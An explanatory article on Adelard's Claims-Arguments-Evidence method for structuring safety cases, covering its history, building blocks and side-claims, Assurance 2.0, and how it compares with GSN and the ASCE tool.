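# Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE): Adelard's method for structuring safety cases

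## What a CAE safety case contains and how Adelard developed it

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a method for structuring safety cases. A safety case is a document, or set of documents, that uses evidence to argue that a particular system, such as the shutdown computer of a nuclear reactor, is safe enough to use. In CAE the argument is a tree, with a claim about the whole system at the top, narrower claims supporting it, and evidence at the bottom in the form of test results, analyses, design documents and operating records. Robin Bloomfield, Peter Bishop and colleagues at Adelard, a London consultancy that is now part of NCC Group, developed the method in the 1990s.

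*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists rail, cars, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence as industries that use safety cases. It names the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most common way of setting out the argument, and CAE as one of the alternatives.

### Why regulators ask for a safety case

The demand for safety cases grew with a change in how British regulators write rules. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the change with the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to put up a rail one metre high, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to keep people from falling over the edge and leaves the method open. An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure. The goal is harder to check, so the owner has to write a safety case, which explains in full why the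 chosen fence or path will keep people safe and gives evidence for that explanation.

Two British inquiries pushed regulators towards setting goals. Lord Robens reported on health and safety law in 1972, and Lord Cullen reported in 1990 on the Piper Alpha oil platform, where 167 people died in 1988. Offshore operators must now submit a safety case showing that they have identified the major accident hazards and made the risks to people as low as reasonably practicable (Stroud, *Assurance Cases*, 2026). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's regulator of workplace safety, bases this approach on the principle that whoever creates a risk is in the best position to control it.

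Penny and colleagues argue that detailed rules work against that principle. An operator that has done everything on the regulator's list has met its legal duty, so after an accident the blame falls on the list and its writers. Rules also record the best practice of their time, and where technology moves fast they can prevent anything better. But setting goals instead makes more work for everyone. The regulator has to judge arguments that rest on different standards from different industries. After several years under goal-based defence standards, some contractors still found it hard to put together a reasonable argument.

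### The definition and the four elements

Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, defined a safety case as a documented set of evidence that makes a valid and convincing argument for calling a system "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment". An adequately safe system may still carry some risk. Because the definition specifies an application and environment, a safety case cannot be made for a component in the abstract. For example, a slow answer can be as bad as no answer in a reactor's protection system, but it does no harm in an off-line program that calculates stresses, where a wrong answer still might.

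*The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995), which first set out the method, contains this definition word for word. Stroud, who works at Adelard, still used it in May 2026, with "dependable" in place of "safe".

The 1998 paper divides a case into four elements:

- A claim is a statement about a property of the system or of one of its subsystems, such as its reliability, accuracy or security.
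- Evidence is whatever the argument starts from. It can be a fact, an assumption, or a subclaim that a lower-level argument supports.
- An argument links the evidence to the claim.
- An inference rule is the rule by which the argument gets from one to the other, for instance a rule of logic or a statistical formula.

A row on response time in the paper's table of examples shows how these fit together. The claim is that the overall design can meet its target response time. The design puts a bound on the total time, assuming every subsystem can keep to a time budget, and the budgets become requirements on the hardware interfaces and the software. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a protection system must act within 500 milliseconds, with 200 allotted to the hardware interfaces and 250 to the software. The inference rule is addition, which gives a total of 450 milliseconds, within the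 target. The claim that the software finishes within 250 milliseconds needs its own argument, perhaps an analysis of the slowest path through the code. Once supported, that claim serves as evidence for the claim about the whole system.

Because a subclaim can play this double role, the same pattern repeats at every level, and a reader can follow the top argument without reading the ones below. The reader can also trace how a change affects the claims above it. For example, if the finished software needs 320 milliseconds, the total becomes 520 and the top claim fails.

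Adding the times needs justification, because the total is a simple sum only if neither part makes the other wait. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, used additive timing as an example of a "side-condition", something that must hold for a set of subclaims to establish the claim above them. Most safety cases at the time left out such conditions. Bloomfield and Bishop found that writers usually broke claims down very informally and seldom made the argument explicit. Adelard later addressed this weakness with building blocks, a small set of permitted argument steps.

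Usage has shifted a little since 1998. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, no longer lists the inference rule as a separate element, which leaves the three that give CAE its name. In the example diagram that Penny and colleagues printed in 2001, subclaims and evidence already have different labels, and "evidence" refers only to the material at the bottom of the tree.

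### Types of argument and sources of evidence

Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish three types of argument. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to stated assumptions to reach a true or false result. Examples include timing analysis, a formal proof that a program meets its specification, and an exhaustive test of a piece of logic. A probabilistic argument uses statistical reasoning to produce a number, such as a mean time to failure. A qualitative argument rests on compliance with rules that bear only indirectly on the property in question, such as the developer having followed a quality management standard or the staff having the right skills and experience.

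A safety case can combine deterministic and probabilistic arguments, provided that their results fit together. In an example from Bishop and Bloomfield's 1995 paper, a deterministic argument shows that a plant is safe as long as at least two feed pumps are available. A separate calculation gives the probability that this assumption fails. The final claim then includes a probability, such as a 0.999 chance of safe operation in a year.

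Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and probabilistic arguments to qualitative ones. Qualitative arguments understandably rank last, since a well-run team can still write faulty software. Bloomfield and Bishop's slogan for this is "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried". But there is little choice for some claims, such as maintainability, which may have to rest on adherence to codes of practice.

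The evidence comes from four main sources: the design, the development process, simulated experience (reliability testing), and prior field experience. The 1995 paper did not list simulated experience as a separate source. The available evidence depends on the system. A new product, unlike an established one, has no field record, so it has to rely on its development process and reliability tests.

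Each source of evidence has limits that the argument must account for. Penny and colleagues estimate that testing can convincingly support a reliability claim only up to a mean time between failures of about 100,000 hours. The SHIP researchers looked at field fault reports for a small industrial controller that sold thousands of units a year. In the second year after release the maker had no faults to fix, which suggests very high reliability. In later years the number of fixes rose again, probably because new features had introduced new faults. For a large, complex controller with fewer sales, the number of fixes hardly changed from year to year. A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence when few units are in use or the design keeps changing.

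### From SHIP to the ASCAD manual

The ideas go back to the 1980s, when Bloomfield, Bishop and their colleague Peter Froome were involved in assessing the computer-based protection system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. They first wrote them down in SHIP, a project under the European Union's environment programme with partners in Britain, France, Italy and Finland. The SHIP researchers reasoned that software does not wear out, so all its faults are design faults, and methods for coping with them might also work for design faults in a whole industrial plant. They tried their structure on an existing safety case for a nuclear pressure vessel and found that its arguments fitted.

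QUARC, a project on the reliability of computer-based systems in the British nuclear industry's safety research programme, developed the method further. Standards soon adopted it. Adelard drafted the safety case requirements for the British defence standards, and in 1997 one of these, Def Stan 00-55, became the first standard to explicitly require a software safety case, according to Bloomfield and Bishop. In February 1998 Bishop and Bloomfield presented their methodology paper at a symposium in Birmingham, and that year Adelard published the full method as the Adelard Safety Case Development manual (ASCAD).

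Adelard's *ASCAD Manual* covers new systems, existing systems that need a safety case, and systems with off-the-shelf software. Much of its content came from the nuclear programme, including work on keeping a case up to date and on worst-case bounds for reliability. The definition of a safety case on the manual's web page, where individuals can request a free copy, adds that the system must be adequately safe "over its lifetime". In 2010, Bloomfield and Bishop called ASCAD "still the only" safety case development manual, although their own reference list includes one with the same title from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

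Accounts differ on how much the method owes to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin held that formal logic's division of arguments into premises and conclusion is too coarse to describe how people really argue. In his best-known example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the grounds are that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant connecting the two is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If someone doubts the warrant, the speaker can offer backing, in this case the nationality statutes. Toulmin's model also has a qualifier, such as "presumably", and a rebuttal, which names the exceptions.

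Toulmin's scheme corresponds closely to CAE. Bishop and colleagues equate his claim with the CAE claim and his grounds with evidence, and treat the CAE argument as his warrant and backing combined. His qualifier and rebuttal have no counterpart in their scheme. They also call Toulmin's work, together with Adelard's experience of real cases, "the basis" of ASCAD. Bloomfield and Bishop were more reserved in 2010, describing their approach as similar to Toulmin's "although developed somewhat independently". The early papers fit the 2010 account better. Neither the 1995 nor the 1998 paper cites Toulmin, and the 1995 paper attributes its structure to mathematical logic, formal methods in programming, fault trees and an earlier software tool for safety arguments.

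### Building the case along with the system

ASCAD also prescribes when to do the safety work. Bishop and Bloomfield use the computer-based protection system of Canada's Darlington reactor to illustrate how expensive it can be when a safety argument is hard to make and a plant stands idle. Assessing the system's software took around 50 person-years, probably more than developing it, and delayed the reactor's start-up, at a cost of many millions of dollars in lost income. They give no breakdown of this figure, so we can't tell from it how much starting the safety work earlier would have saved.

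Penny and colleagues say the usual mistake, in their experience, is to treat the safety case as a "bolt-on" accessory and write it once the system exists. By then the evidence may be missing. They mention tests that do not address the safety goals, bought-in components with little record of their integrity, and fault histories without recorded operating hours. The team then has to repeat work or change a finished design.

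Bishop and Bloomfield's remedy is "design for assessment", in which the team drafts a preliminary safety case for each candidate design while the architecture is still open. The team asks whether the design performs the safety functions, whether the arguments for it are credible, and what both the system and its case will cost to build and maintain. It can then reject a design that works but would be very expensive to justify. Bishop and Bloomfield's conservative rules of thumb are to keep the design simple, avoid novelty, and make sure the evidence will be easy to get.

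The safety case for a large system has layers. The top layer sets a maximum accident rate for the whole plant. Engineers use it to derive targets for each safety function's dangerous failure rate and availability, then requirements for the computer system, and then separate requirements for its hardware and software. Each subsystem has a subsidiary safety case, whose conclusions serve as subclaims in the case one level up. A company that hires subcontractors can make a subsystem's safety case a contract deliverable.

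The layers are useful only if a reader can trace the links between them. In the lower layers, a general requirement such as security becomes password checks, encryption and network isolation, and the case has to record which requirement each feature serves. Otherwise an engineer might later remove a feature without noticing that a claim depended on it.

The structure of the argument should stay broadly the same over the system's life while the evidence becomes more complete. For example, the test coverage achieved replaces the coverage planned. Some assumptions, such as a component's failure rate, may be plausible but unverified when the system is ready. The regulator can then accept the system conditionally, and the operator monitors those assumptions in service and adds the field data to the safety case.

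### Two arguments for one claim

CAE allows two or more independent arguments, often called legs, for the same claim, so that the claim still has support if one of them contains an unnoticed mistake. The pressure vessel case that the SHIP project studied has two legs. One uses fracture mechanics and two safeguards, periodic inspection for cracks and continuous leak detection, either of which should be enough to keep the reactor safe. The other uses the record of similar vessels.

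A safety claim that rests on a single system needs diverse argument legs, but if there are two diverse systems, one argument for each is enough. In 1995 Bishop and Bloomfield described a boiler controller with a single, largely formal argument for its safety. That argument had no protection against a wrong assumption, so they thought the boiler should ideally have a separate safety system as well.

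It is hard to say how much confidence a second leg adds. Bloomfield and Bishop report research showing that legs do not fail independently, so multiplying their doubts together gives too optimistic a result. If each of two legs leaves 10% doubt about a claim, multiplying gives a combined doubt of 1%. But suppose both legs rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the rest of each leg's doubt is independent of the other's. The chance that both fail together is then about 5.3%, more than five times as high. The research itself was theoretical and covered idealised cases with two legs, so it gives no number to apply to a real plant.

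In British nuclear practice, no technique can count towards both legs, which guards against the overlap. In the scheme that Stroud presented in 2026, one leg shows that the manufacturer followed best practice, and the other consists of checks made independently of the manufacturer, such as statistical testing or analysis of the code. The legs can still share assumptions, since two different techniques can test a system against the same mistaken specification.

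## The five building blocks and how each one works

The 1998 method allowed a safety case's argument to take almost any shape, and practice came to vary widely. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* (Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield, 2015) explains that the many styles made it hard to compare cases or to give the diagrams an exact meaning. A reviewer who saw a claim with four boxes under it could not always tell whether the four together proved the claim, made it likely, or were just headings for the material.

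In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived the building blocks from the structures of real cases in the defence, medical, financial and nuclear sectors. Five blocks could express most of the arguments in those cases: decomposition, substitution, concretion, calculation or proof, and evidence incorporation. Netkachova and colleagues do not give the number of cases or describe the steps that did not fit, so it is hard to tell how much the blocks could not express.

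### The side-claim

Each block is a single step, in which an argument node links a parent claim to the subclaims or evidence below it. Most blocks also have a side-claim, which states the condition under which the step is valid. Early papers call it a side-warrant, a term that goes back to Toulmin.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write the logic of a block as follows, where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies":

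side-claim ∧ subclaim 1 ∧ … ∧ subclaim n ⇒ parent claim

In this formula the side-claim is another subclaim, and it needs its own evidence or argument. Drawing it separately helps reviewers see it. This is useful because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), the doubts left in a case often concern conditions of this kind.

Adelard's own diagrams do not always show side-claims. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) say that they often leave these out of an outline for brevity, and that a real case would have to state and justify them.

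### Decomposition

Decomposition divides a claim into subclaims about parts. To show that a system X has a property P, the writer shows that each of its parts has P. The side-claim has two halves:

- X = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ
- P(X₁) ∧ P(X₂) ∧ … ∧ P(Xₙ) ⇒ P(X)

The first half means that X consists only of the listed parts. The second means that if every part has the property, the whole does too.

The second half holds for some properties and not for others. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, gives an example of each. A program will generate no run-time exceptions if none of its components does. But showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe doesn't show that the aeroplane is safe, because safe parts can still make an unsafe whole.

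The "parts" need not be physical. Adelard's list of decompositions, as Rushby paraphrases it, includes these:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Component | No component of the program generates a run-time exception |
| Architecture | The design stops faults spreading, so claims about each component can assume fairly benign surroundings |
| Property | Security becomes confidentiality, integrity and availability |
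| Environment | The aircraft is on the ground, in the air, or in transition |
| Function | Each sub-function has a suitable subclaim |
| Mode | Take-off, climb, cruise |
| Configuration | The claim holds for each configuration of the system |
| Phase | A reactor's operation, then its disposal |

Rushby was surprised that hazards were missing, because dividing a claim by hazard is one of the most common ways to argue for safety. He suggests that Adelard may have counted hazards as part of the environment.

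The first half of the side-claim usually fails because the writer has forgotten a combination. Two hazards need at least three subclaims: one for each hazard alone and one for both together. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, find the same mistake in a system with two redundant subsystems, A and B, either of which is enough for safety. The writer needs subclaims for A alone, B alone, and both, because nobody knows in advance which one will be working, and if both are, they might interfere with each other. The tempting mistake is to argue that A works or B works and then support only the claim about A.

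A few decompositions need no side-claim. "The system is secure and reliable" follows from "the system is secure" and "the system is reliable" by logic alone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline safety case for an AI system, calls this a "deductive decomposition" and includes no side-claim for it.

### Substitution

Substitution replaces a claim about one object, P(X), with a claim about an equivalent object, Q(Y). The writer proves Q(Y) and gives a side-claim that it is equivalent to P(X). A manufacturer may argue that a new medical device is safe because it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, or an engineer may apply a result from a model to the real system. The step is valid as long as Q(Y) implies P(X), even if the two claims are not equivalent.

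Sometimes the object stays the same and the property changes. In the 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues replace "this object has property P" with "this object meets requirements R". The side-claim is that the requirements capture the property, so they must be well-defined, complete and valid. If nobody wrote a requirement about fog for a self-driving car's sensor, the sensor could meet every requirement and still be unsafe.

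The justification for a substitution can be long and technical, and Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to keep it out of the tree. They discuss an example by Michael Holloway of NASA, in which a father wants an assurance case that his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's case rests on four points: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accident, has a good reputation, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive less safely than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists examine whether these are the right four points, and whether they are enough, in a separate "theory" of young men's driving. The argument would then cite the theory, with side-claims that it is credible and that it applies to Tim.

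### Concretion

Concretion gives a vague claim a more precise meaning. The claim P(X) becomes P₁(X₁), and the side-claim records the replacements P := P₁ and X := X₁. "Safe" might become a limit on the probability of certain losses, and "secure" might become "secure against these threats".

The writer also has to explain why the new wording is demanding enough. In an example from the 2024 report, an electrician has installed a light and the claim is that the light is "OK". The argument covers the bulb, the switch and the wiring, but it relies on the unstated assumption that "OK" means "OK now", so a bulb that fails next week would pass. Bloomfield and colleagues note that doubt about a concretion near the top of the case calls everything below it into question, because the case may be establishing the wrong claim.

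### Calculation or proof

In a calculation block, the value b of a property of the system follows from the values a₁ to aᵢ of related properties. The side-claim is the formula b = F(a₁, …, aᵢ).

One of Rushby's examples is the average time to retrieve data that may be in a fast cache or in slower memory. With invented figures of 1 ms for the cache, 9 ms for memory and a 75% chance that the data is in the cache, the average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3 ms. The formula is wrong if the system always searches the cache first and the 9 ms doesn't include that search. The true average would then be 3.25 ms, even though every input was correct.

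The block also covers formal proofs, including those that a computer carries out or checks. A proof about a design does not by itself establish anything about the finished product, so it usually needs a substitution above it.

### Evidence incorporation

Evidence incorporation sits at the bottom of the tree and links a claim P(X) directly to results R. The original diagram shows no side-claim for this block, but later versions allow one for conditions such as the assumptions behind a test procedure.

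The step fails when the evidence is about something slightly different from the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a claim that a test oracle, the means of judging whether each test came out right, is sound. The evidence is that engineers validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system. The requirements have changed a little since then, and the evidence does not show how the oracle handles the changed ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence is worth nothing without further information. A substitution from the old version to the new would have exposed the problem, because its side-claim would have been that the change made no difference to the oracle.

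### A shutdown system in five steps

Suppose a plant has an automatic shutdown system with an input stage, a logic stage and an output stage. The 10 ms limit and the stage times below come from an example by Rushby, and the rest is invented. The table shows one branch, from the top claim down to the evidence.

| Block | Parent claim | Support | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | The shutdown system responds in time | The installed system sends its signal within 10 ms of a dangerous reading | A signal within 10 ms is early enough to prevent harm |
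| Decomposition | The installed system sends its signal within 10 ms | It does so during start-up, at full power and during maintenance | The plant has no other modes, and a change of mode cannot delay a response |
| Calculation | At full power, it sends its signal within 10 ms | The stages take at most 3, 4 and 2 ms, which makes 9 ms | The stages run one after another, and passing the signal between them adds no delay |
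| Substitution | At full power, the installed logic stage takes at most 4 ms | On a test rig, the logic stage of a matching unit never took more than 4 ms | Both units have the same hardware, software and settings, and the tests covered full-power conditions and the slowest path through the logic |
| Evidence incorporation | On the test rig, the logic stage never took more than 4 ms | The timing report | The report covers every test run, and the rig's clock was accurate |

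The finished branch leaves nine claims unsupported: two about modes, two about stages and five side-claims. This is the method's main drawback, since the writer of a free-form case might never have written down the side-claims.

They also show what a later change affects. If engineers update the installed software after the rig tests, the timing report is still accurate and the last row still holds. But the substitution's side-claim is now false, so the claim about the installed logic stage loses its support, and so does every claim above it.

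A claim that loses its support is unsupported until someone repairs the argument, but it is not necessarily false. If the logic stage takes 4.5 ms, the subclaim "at most 4 ms" is false, but the total is 9.5 ms and the system still meets its limit. As Bloomfield and colleagues point out in the 2024 report, concluding that the parent claim is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

### Rules for a well-formed tree

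Netkachova and colleagues also restrict how the blocks fit together. They call the result the CAE normal form, and their plugin for Adelard's ASCE software checks it. The rules are:

- A claim connects only to argument nodes, never directly to another claim.
- An argument node connects only to claims and evidence, and it supports exactly one claim.
- Only one argument supports each claim.
- Every argument node has at least one subclaim or item of evidence below it.
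- Evidence is always at the bottom, with nothing supporting it.
- A claim or an item of evidence may support more than one argument.

Because of the last rule, the "tree" can have cross-links.

The one-argument rule still allows the two independent legs that British nuclear cases use. The writer puts a single decomposition block under the claim, with a subclaim for each leg. Bloomfield and Rushby do this in the 2025 report for the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. One subclaim rests on testing and the other on static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The side-claim is that the two methods are diverse enough and together are sufficient.

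The decomposition joins the legs with "and". With "or", the writer could finish one leg and drop the other, which would defeat the purpose of having two. Bloomfield and colleagues know of only one good use for "or" in a positive argument, a reusable template in which each real system needs only one branch.

If the legs are joined with "and", a mistake in one leaves the parent claim unsupported even when the other is sound, although the purpose of a second leg is to protect the claim against such a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore calculate, separately from the logic, how much confidence a second leg adds.

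### Choosing the next block

Netkachova and colleagues drew a "helping hand", a picture of a hand with hints and questions to help writers choose among the blocks. The writer only has to ask which block fits best, rather than how to develop the case further. Bloomfield and Rushby have kept the picture in Assurance 2.0, their stricter successor to CAE, to remedy what they call the "bewilderment of choice".

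A typical case under Assurance 2.0 uses the blocks in a rough order. Concretions near the top make the general claims precise. Substitutions then lead from abstract descriptions of the system to its implementation, and evidence incorporation comes last. Decompositions and calculations can appear anywhere.

### Deductive and inductive steps

A step is deductive if its parent claim must be true whenever the subclaims and side-claim are true. If their truth only makes the parent claim likely, the step is inductive. In 2015 Rushby treated assurance cases as inductive arguments, which can't prove their conclusions. By 2020 he and Bloomfield wanted steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

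Their main reason for preferring deductive steps is that every inductive step leaves some doubt unstated. For example, if a writer divides a safety claim by hazard using an inductive step, the list of hazards may be incomplete, and the reader has to guess how much that matters. A deductive step needs a side-claim that the list is complete and covers the hazards in combination, which the writer has to support and a reviewer can challenge.

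This is too much to ask early in a project, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder side-claim, "something missing here", which makes the step formally deductive but has no evidence behind it. The case can't be complete until someone replaces the placeholder.

Deductive steps do not make the conclusion certain. For example, the evidence that a list of hazards is complete may be that a competent team diligently applied an accepted method, but such a team can still miss a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their premises are only "reasonable or plausible", and that the conclusion is therefore no more certain. They call the approach Natural Language Deductivism, a label the philosopher Trudy Govier coined as a criticism, because arguments in ordinary debate do not work this way. They reply that a safety case is not an ordinary debate. The gain seems real but limited, because the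 doubt remains, but it is now in the side-claims and the evidence, where a reviewer can find it.

### Measured claims and useful claims

Evidence needs different treatment because the step from a test report to a claim about the world is never purely logical. Assurance 2.0 usually splits this step in two. An evidence incorporation block supports a measured claim about what the evidence is. A substitution block above it then leads to a useful claim about what the evidence means. The last two rows of the shutdown example follow this pattern.

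Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example comes from software testing. The measured claim is that the tests reached a specified level of coverage, a measure of how thoroughly they exercised the program. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging routines that a fault might activate. In the 2025 report, they suggest a side-claim for the substitution, that the engineers measured coverage on the executable code. If the engineers measured it on the source code instead, the measured claim may be true, but the useful claim does not follow from it.

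With two stages, a reviewer can accept the test report and still dispute what it shows. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the useful claim were false. If the evidence would be equally likely whether the claim were true or false, it gives no reason to believe the claim.

### The sixth block

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* still listed five blocks in October 2024. Their December 2025 report lists six, adding the exact defeater. A defeater is a recorded doubt or objection. Most defeaters are comments on the argument, but an exact defeater is a step within it. It states the negation of the parent claim, and the writer then tries to refute the negation. The parent claim is true exactly when the negation is false.

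For the electrician's light, the exact defeater would be "the light is faulty". The writer refutes it by showing that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all free of faults. This works only if the light has no other way to fail, so the writer must again show that the list is complete.

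## How CAE differs from GSN, and the ASCE tool that supports both

Researchers at the University of York created the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and Tim Kelly developed much of it in his doctoral thesis there. A GSN diagram, like a CAE tree, runs from a claim about the whole system down to the evidence. According to Rushby, the notations differ mainly in the shapes of their boxes and the direction of their arrows, which point down in GSN and up in CAE. He sees a larger difference in how people use them. CAE users put more effort into justifying each step, so the text behind an argument node can be long, while GSN users rely more on the diagram to convey the argument.

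### The elements of GSN

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation for people who work in system safety, maintains the definition of GSN. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) has six main elements:

| GSN element | Content | Place in CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Claim |
| Strategy | How the subgoals support the goal | Argument |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence |
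| Context | Definitions, scope or background documents | Text of the claim |
| Assumption | A statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported | Side-claim, which needs support |
| Justification | The reason for a goal or strategy | Text of the argument node |

CAE's claims, arguments and evidence closely match GSN's goals, strategies and solutions, but the two notations handle context differently. A CAE claim may itself explain its terms and scope, according to Adelard's guidance page *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. GSN puts this material in separate nodes, which makes it easier to see but fills up the diagram. In the GSN standard's main example, for a control system, eight of the 22 nodes hold context, assumptions or justifications.

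The context node has also caused confusion. In the example, a node labelled "Control System Definition" accompanies the goal that the system is acceptably safe. Patrick Graydon of NASA, whose analysis Rushby summarises, found that such a node could be read as a claim that the system in operation matches the definition, as extra information, or merely as an explanation of what "control system" means. If the operator has modified the system since someone wrote the definition, the first reading makes the safety case contain a false claim. On the third reading, the case includes no claim that the two match, so someone has to establish that separately.

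Graydon recommends the third reading. Rushby adds that the definitions could then move out of the diagram into linked text, which is close to what CAE does. The 2021 GSN standard still allows a context node to hold either a reference or a statement.

### One step in both notations

The top step of the control-system example has one goal and two subgoals. The second subgoal refers to a safety integrity level (SIL), which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software. The right-hand column shows the same step as a CAE decomposition block, with an invented argument and side-claim.

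| | GSN | CAE with building blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Goal: the control system is acceptably safe to operate | Claim: the same |
| Reasoning | None | Argument: decomposition into hazard control and software development |
| Condition | None | Side-claim: the list of hazards is complete, and the two subclaims together are enough for acceptable safety |
| Support | Goal 1: all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated. Goal 2: the software has been developed to a suitable SIL | Subclaims: the same two |

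In GSN, only the two arrows indicate that the subgoals are meant to be enough to establish the top goal. The first subgoal covers only identified hazards, so the top goal doesn't follow unless those are all the hazards. The GSN diagram includes the assumption "All hazards have been identified", but an assumption in GSN needs no evidence. In the CAE version, the same statement is part of a side-claim, and the case is unfinished until someone supports that claim.

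It's also unclear what the second subgoal adds. One reader might take good software development as protection against hazards that the analysis missed, and another as a reason to trust the mitigations. Rushby warns that if the strategy is left out, readers may each supply a different one. He regards the omission as an abbreviation, acceptable only if everyone knows exactly what it stands for.

The next step down does have a strategy, "Argument over each identified hazard". Its subgoals are that hazard H1 has been eliminated, that H2's probability is below one in a million per year, and that H3's is below one in a thousand per year. GSN and CAE are much closer here, since the strategy becomes the text of a CAE decomposition block. The block would still need a side-claim that these are the only identified hazards and that the two probabilities are low enough. The GSN diagram refers to the hazard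 list and the tolerability targets in context nodes, but no node states that the figures meet the targets.

Rushby reports that CAE, unlike GSN, requires an argument between a claim and its subclaims. But Adelard's guidance page calls the argument node "optional", though often good practice, and permits a direct link where the approach is straightforward or the audience understands it well. Adelard's page on GSN, *Goal structuring notation*, describes the strategy node in almost the same words. The strict rule therefore applies to CAE with building blocks, whose normal form forbids direct links between claims. A free-form CAE diagram can have the same gap as the GSN example.

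GSN also allows several strategies under one goal, all of them required to support it. In the CAE normal form, each line of reasoning has its own subclaim instead, like the two legs of a nuclear case. Rushby prefers this longer form because it leaves a place to explain why all the lines are required.

### Blocks, patterns and templates

A CAE building block covers one step of an argument, while a GSN pattern covers a whole argument or a large part of one. Patterns have placeholders for system-specific details, and symbols for parts the writer can repeat, omit or choose among. Kelly's thesis included a collection of patterns drawn from examples, and later researchers wrote patterns for software and for systems with off-the-shelf components. CAE has templates of similar size. Adelard published a set for weapons and explosives that the British armed forces buy and maintain, with guidance on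 writing and reviewing the cases.

Larger units save more work, but it is harder to tell when they apply. Rushby points out that a block's side-claim can state exactly when the step is valid, but this is hard to do for a complete argument. Guidance for patterns therefore often consists of critical questions for the writer. SCSC also expects pattern authors to describe where the pattern applies, what it assumes and what work remains after using it.

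The 2021 standard added its own template for arguments that repeat the same structure many times. The writer draws the structure once and puts the details in a table. SCSC's slides *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) give an example in which software controls an aircraft engine's fuel. The table lists two hazards, fuel starvation and fuel exhaustion. The software can contribute to the first in three ways and to the second in two, so one drawing stands for five branches.

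Netkachova and colleagues describe CAE templates as structures made of blocks, and planned to build GSN patterns in the same way, which would give each step in a pattern its own side-claim. It is unclear how much people reuse patterns. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, found very few reports of reuse, particularly between organisations, and attributed this mainly to how few people publish their experience.

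### The case for GSN

GSN has a free public standard, which its users wrote and have revised twice since 2011. Adelard is one of the contributors. CAE comes mostly from Adelard and its academic partners. GSN is also more familiar to researchers. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) reviews 51 studies of security assurance cases, of which 27 propose GSN, nine propose CAE, and three more use an extension of CAE. These counts cover publications, so they don't show what companies use.

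*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) credits GSN with finer decomposition than CAE and with support for patterns and modules. The claim about decomposition seems weak when CAE is used with building blocks, which make the writer spell out every step. The claim about modules is stronger, since Rushby found that modular CAE in Adelard's software appeared to be based on GSN's extensions.

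A module is a part of the argument that a team can develop separately. If another module supports a goal, the writer can cite that goal as an "away goal" without copying the argument beneath it. Version 3 of the standard defines an interface for each module, which lists the goals the module supports, the goals that still need support from elsewhere, and the relevant context. A supplier can publish this interface and keep the rest of its argument confidential.

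Both teams must mean the same thing by the shared goal. Suppose a brake supplier shows that a train stops within 800 metres on dry rails, and the train builder relies on that figure in all weather. Each module could look sound while the combined argument fails. Rushby complained in 2015 that no tool checked for such mismatches. Under the 2021 standard, a writer who cites an away goal also asserts that its context is consistent with the new one. This assertion makes the responsibility clear, but someone still has to check that it is true.

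Version 3 also added a way to record challenges. A dashed arrow runs from an objection to the element or link it challenges, and a cross marks whatever the objection defeats. Adelard added nodes for defeaters (recorded doubts) to its CAE notation the following year.

Another extension lets the writer put a black square on a link and attach a separate argument for having confidence in that link. In the control-system example, a square below the top goal could lead to an argument that the two subgoals are enough. This would serve much of the purpose of a CAE side-claim. Rushby objected to an earlier version of the idea, arguing that the reason subgoals support a goal is a justification, which belongs in the argument itself, and that treating it as a claim about confidence confuses justification with confidence.

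### How ASCE works

Adelard built its Assurance and Safety Case Environment (ASCE) for CAE, but by 2015 ASCE was reportedly also the most widely used tool for GSN. SCSC's *Tools*, a list last updated in May 2025, describes eight GSN tools, including ASCE, NASA's AdvoCATE and the web-based NOR-STA, but only the ASCE entry mentions CAE.

ASCE supports both notations because each has its own schema, a file that defines the types of node and link and how they look on screen. The schema also lets ASCE check a diagram against the notation's rules. Users can write their own schemas, as well as plugins that add new functions. For example, one schema represents fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to cause an accident, and a plugin can analyse the trees.

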